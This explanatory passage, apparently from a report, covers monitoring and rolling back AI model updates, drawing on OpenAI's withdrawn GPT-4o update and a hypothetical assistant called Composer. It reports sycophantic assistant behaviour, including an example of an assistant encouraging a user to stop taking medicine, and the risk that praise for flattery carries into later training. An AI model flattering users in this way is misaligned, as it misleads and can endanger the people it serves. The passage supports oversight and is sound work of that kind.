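Composer's declining edit rate shows why a developer should monitor what the assistant does as well as how much reward it gets. Useful measures include answer length and the shares of answers that make an edit, ask a question or praise the user. The developer should also keep a small, random group of users on the old version for a few weeks. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a rise in complaints came from the update or from something else, such as a holiday or a news event. Monitoring still misses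 errors that neither users nor automatic checks notice, so experts need to keep reading random samples of answers.

OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update give no numerical rule for withdrawing a version. A developer could set such rules before release, when nobody is under pressure to defend the update. It might stop the rollout if scores in a domain fall by more than the agreed margin in two separate tests, and hold it back if two experts independently object to the same behaviour. For severe harm, such as encouraging a user to stop taking medicine, the developer could return to the old version after one confirmed case while it investigates. A false alarm would mean that users had an older assistant for a few days.

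Changing the system prompt can help while the developer restores the old model, but OpenAI notes that this affects answers less than further training does. The previous version may also be unsafe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, report that the version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A developer should therefore keep several older versions and run any new test on them too. A test for sycophancy written after the April update could have shown which earlier version was free of the problem.

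Restoring the earlier weights doesn't remove the feedback that the withdrawn version collected. If users praised its flattery, those reactions are still in the feedback log and could be used in the next update. The developer needs to record which version wrote each answer, keep the withdrawn version's lessons out of training and replay, and delete any stored in the assistant's memory.
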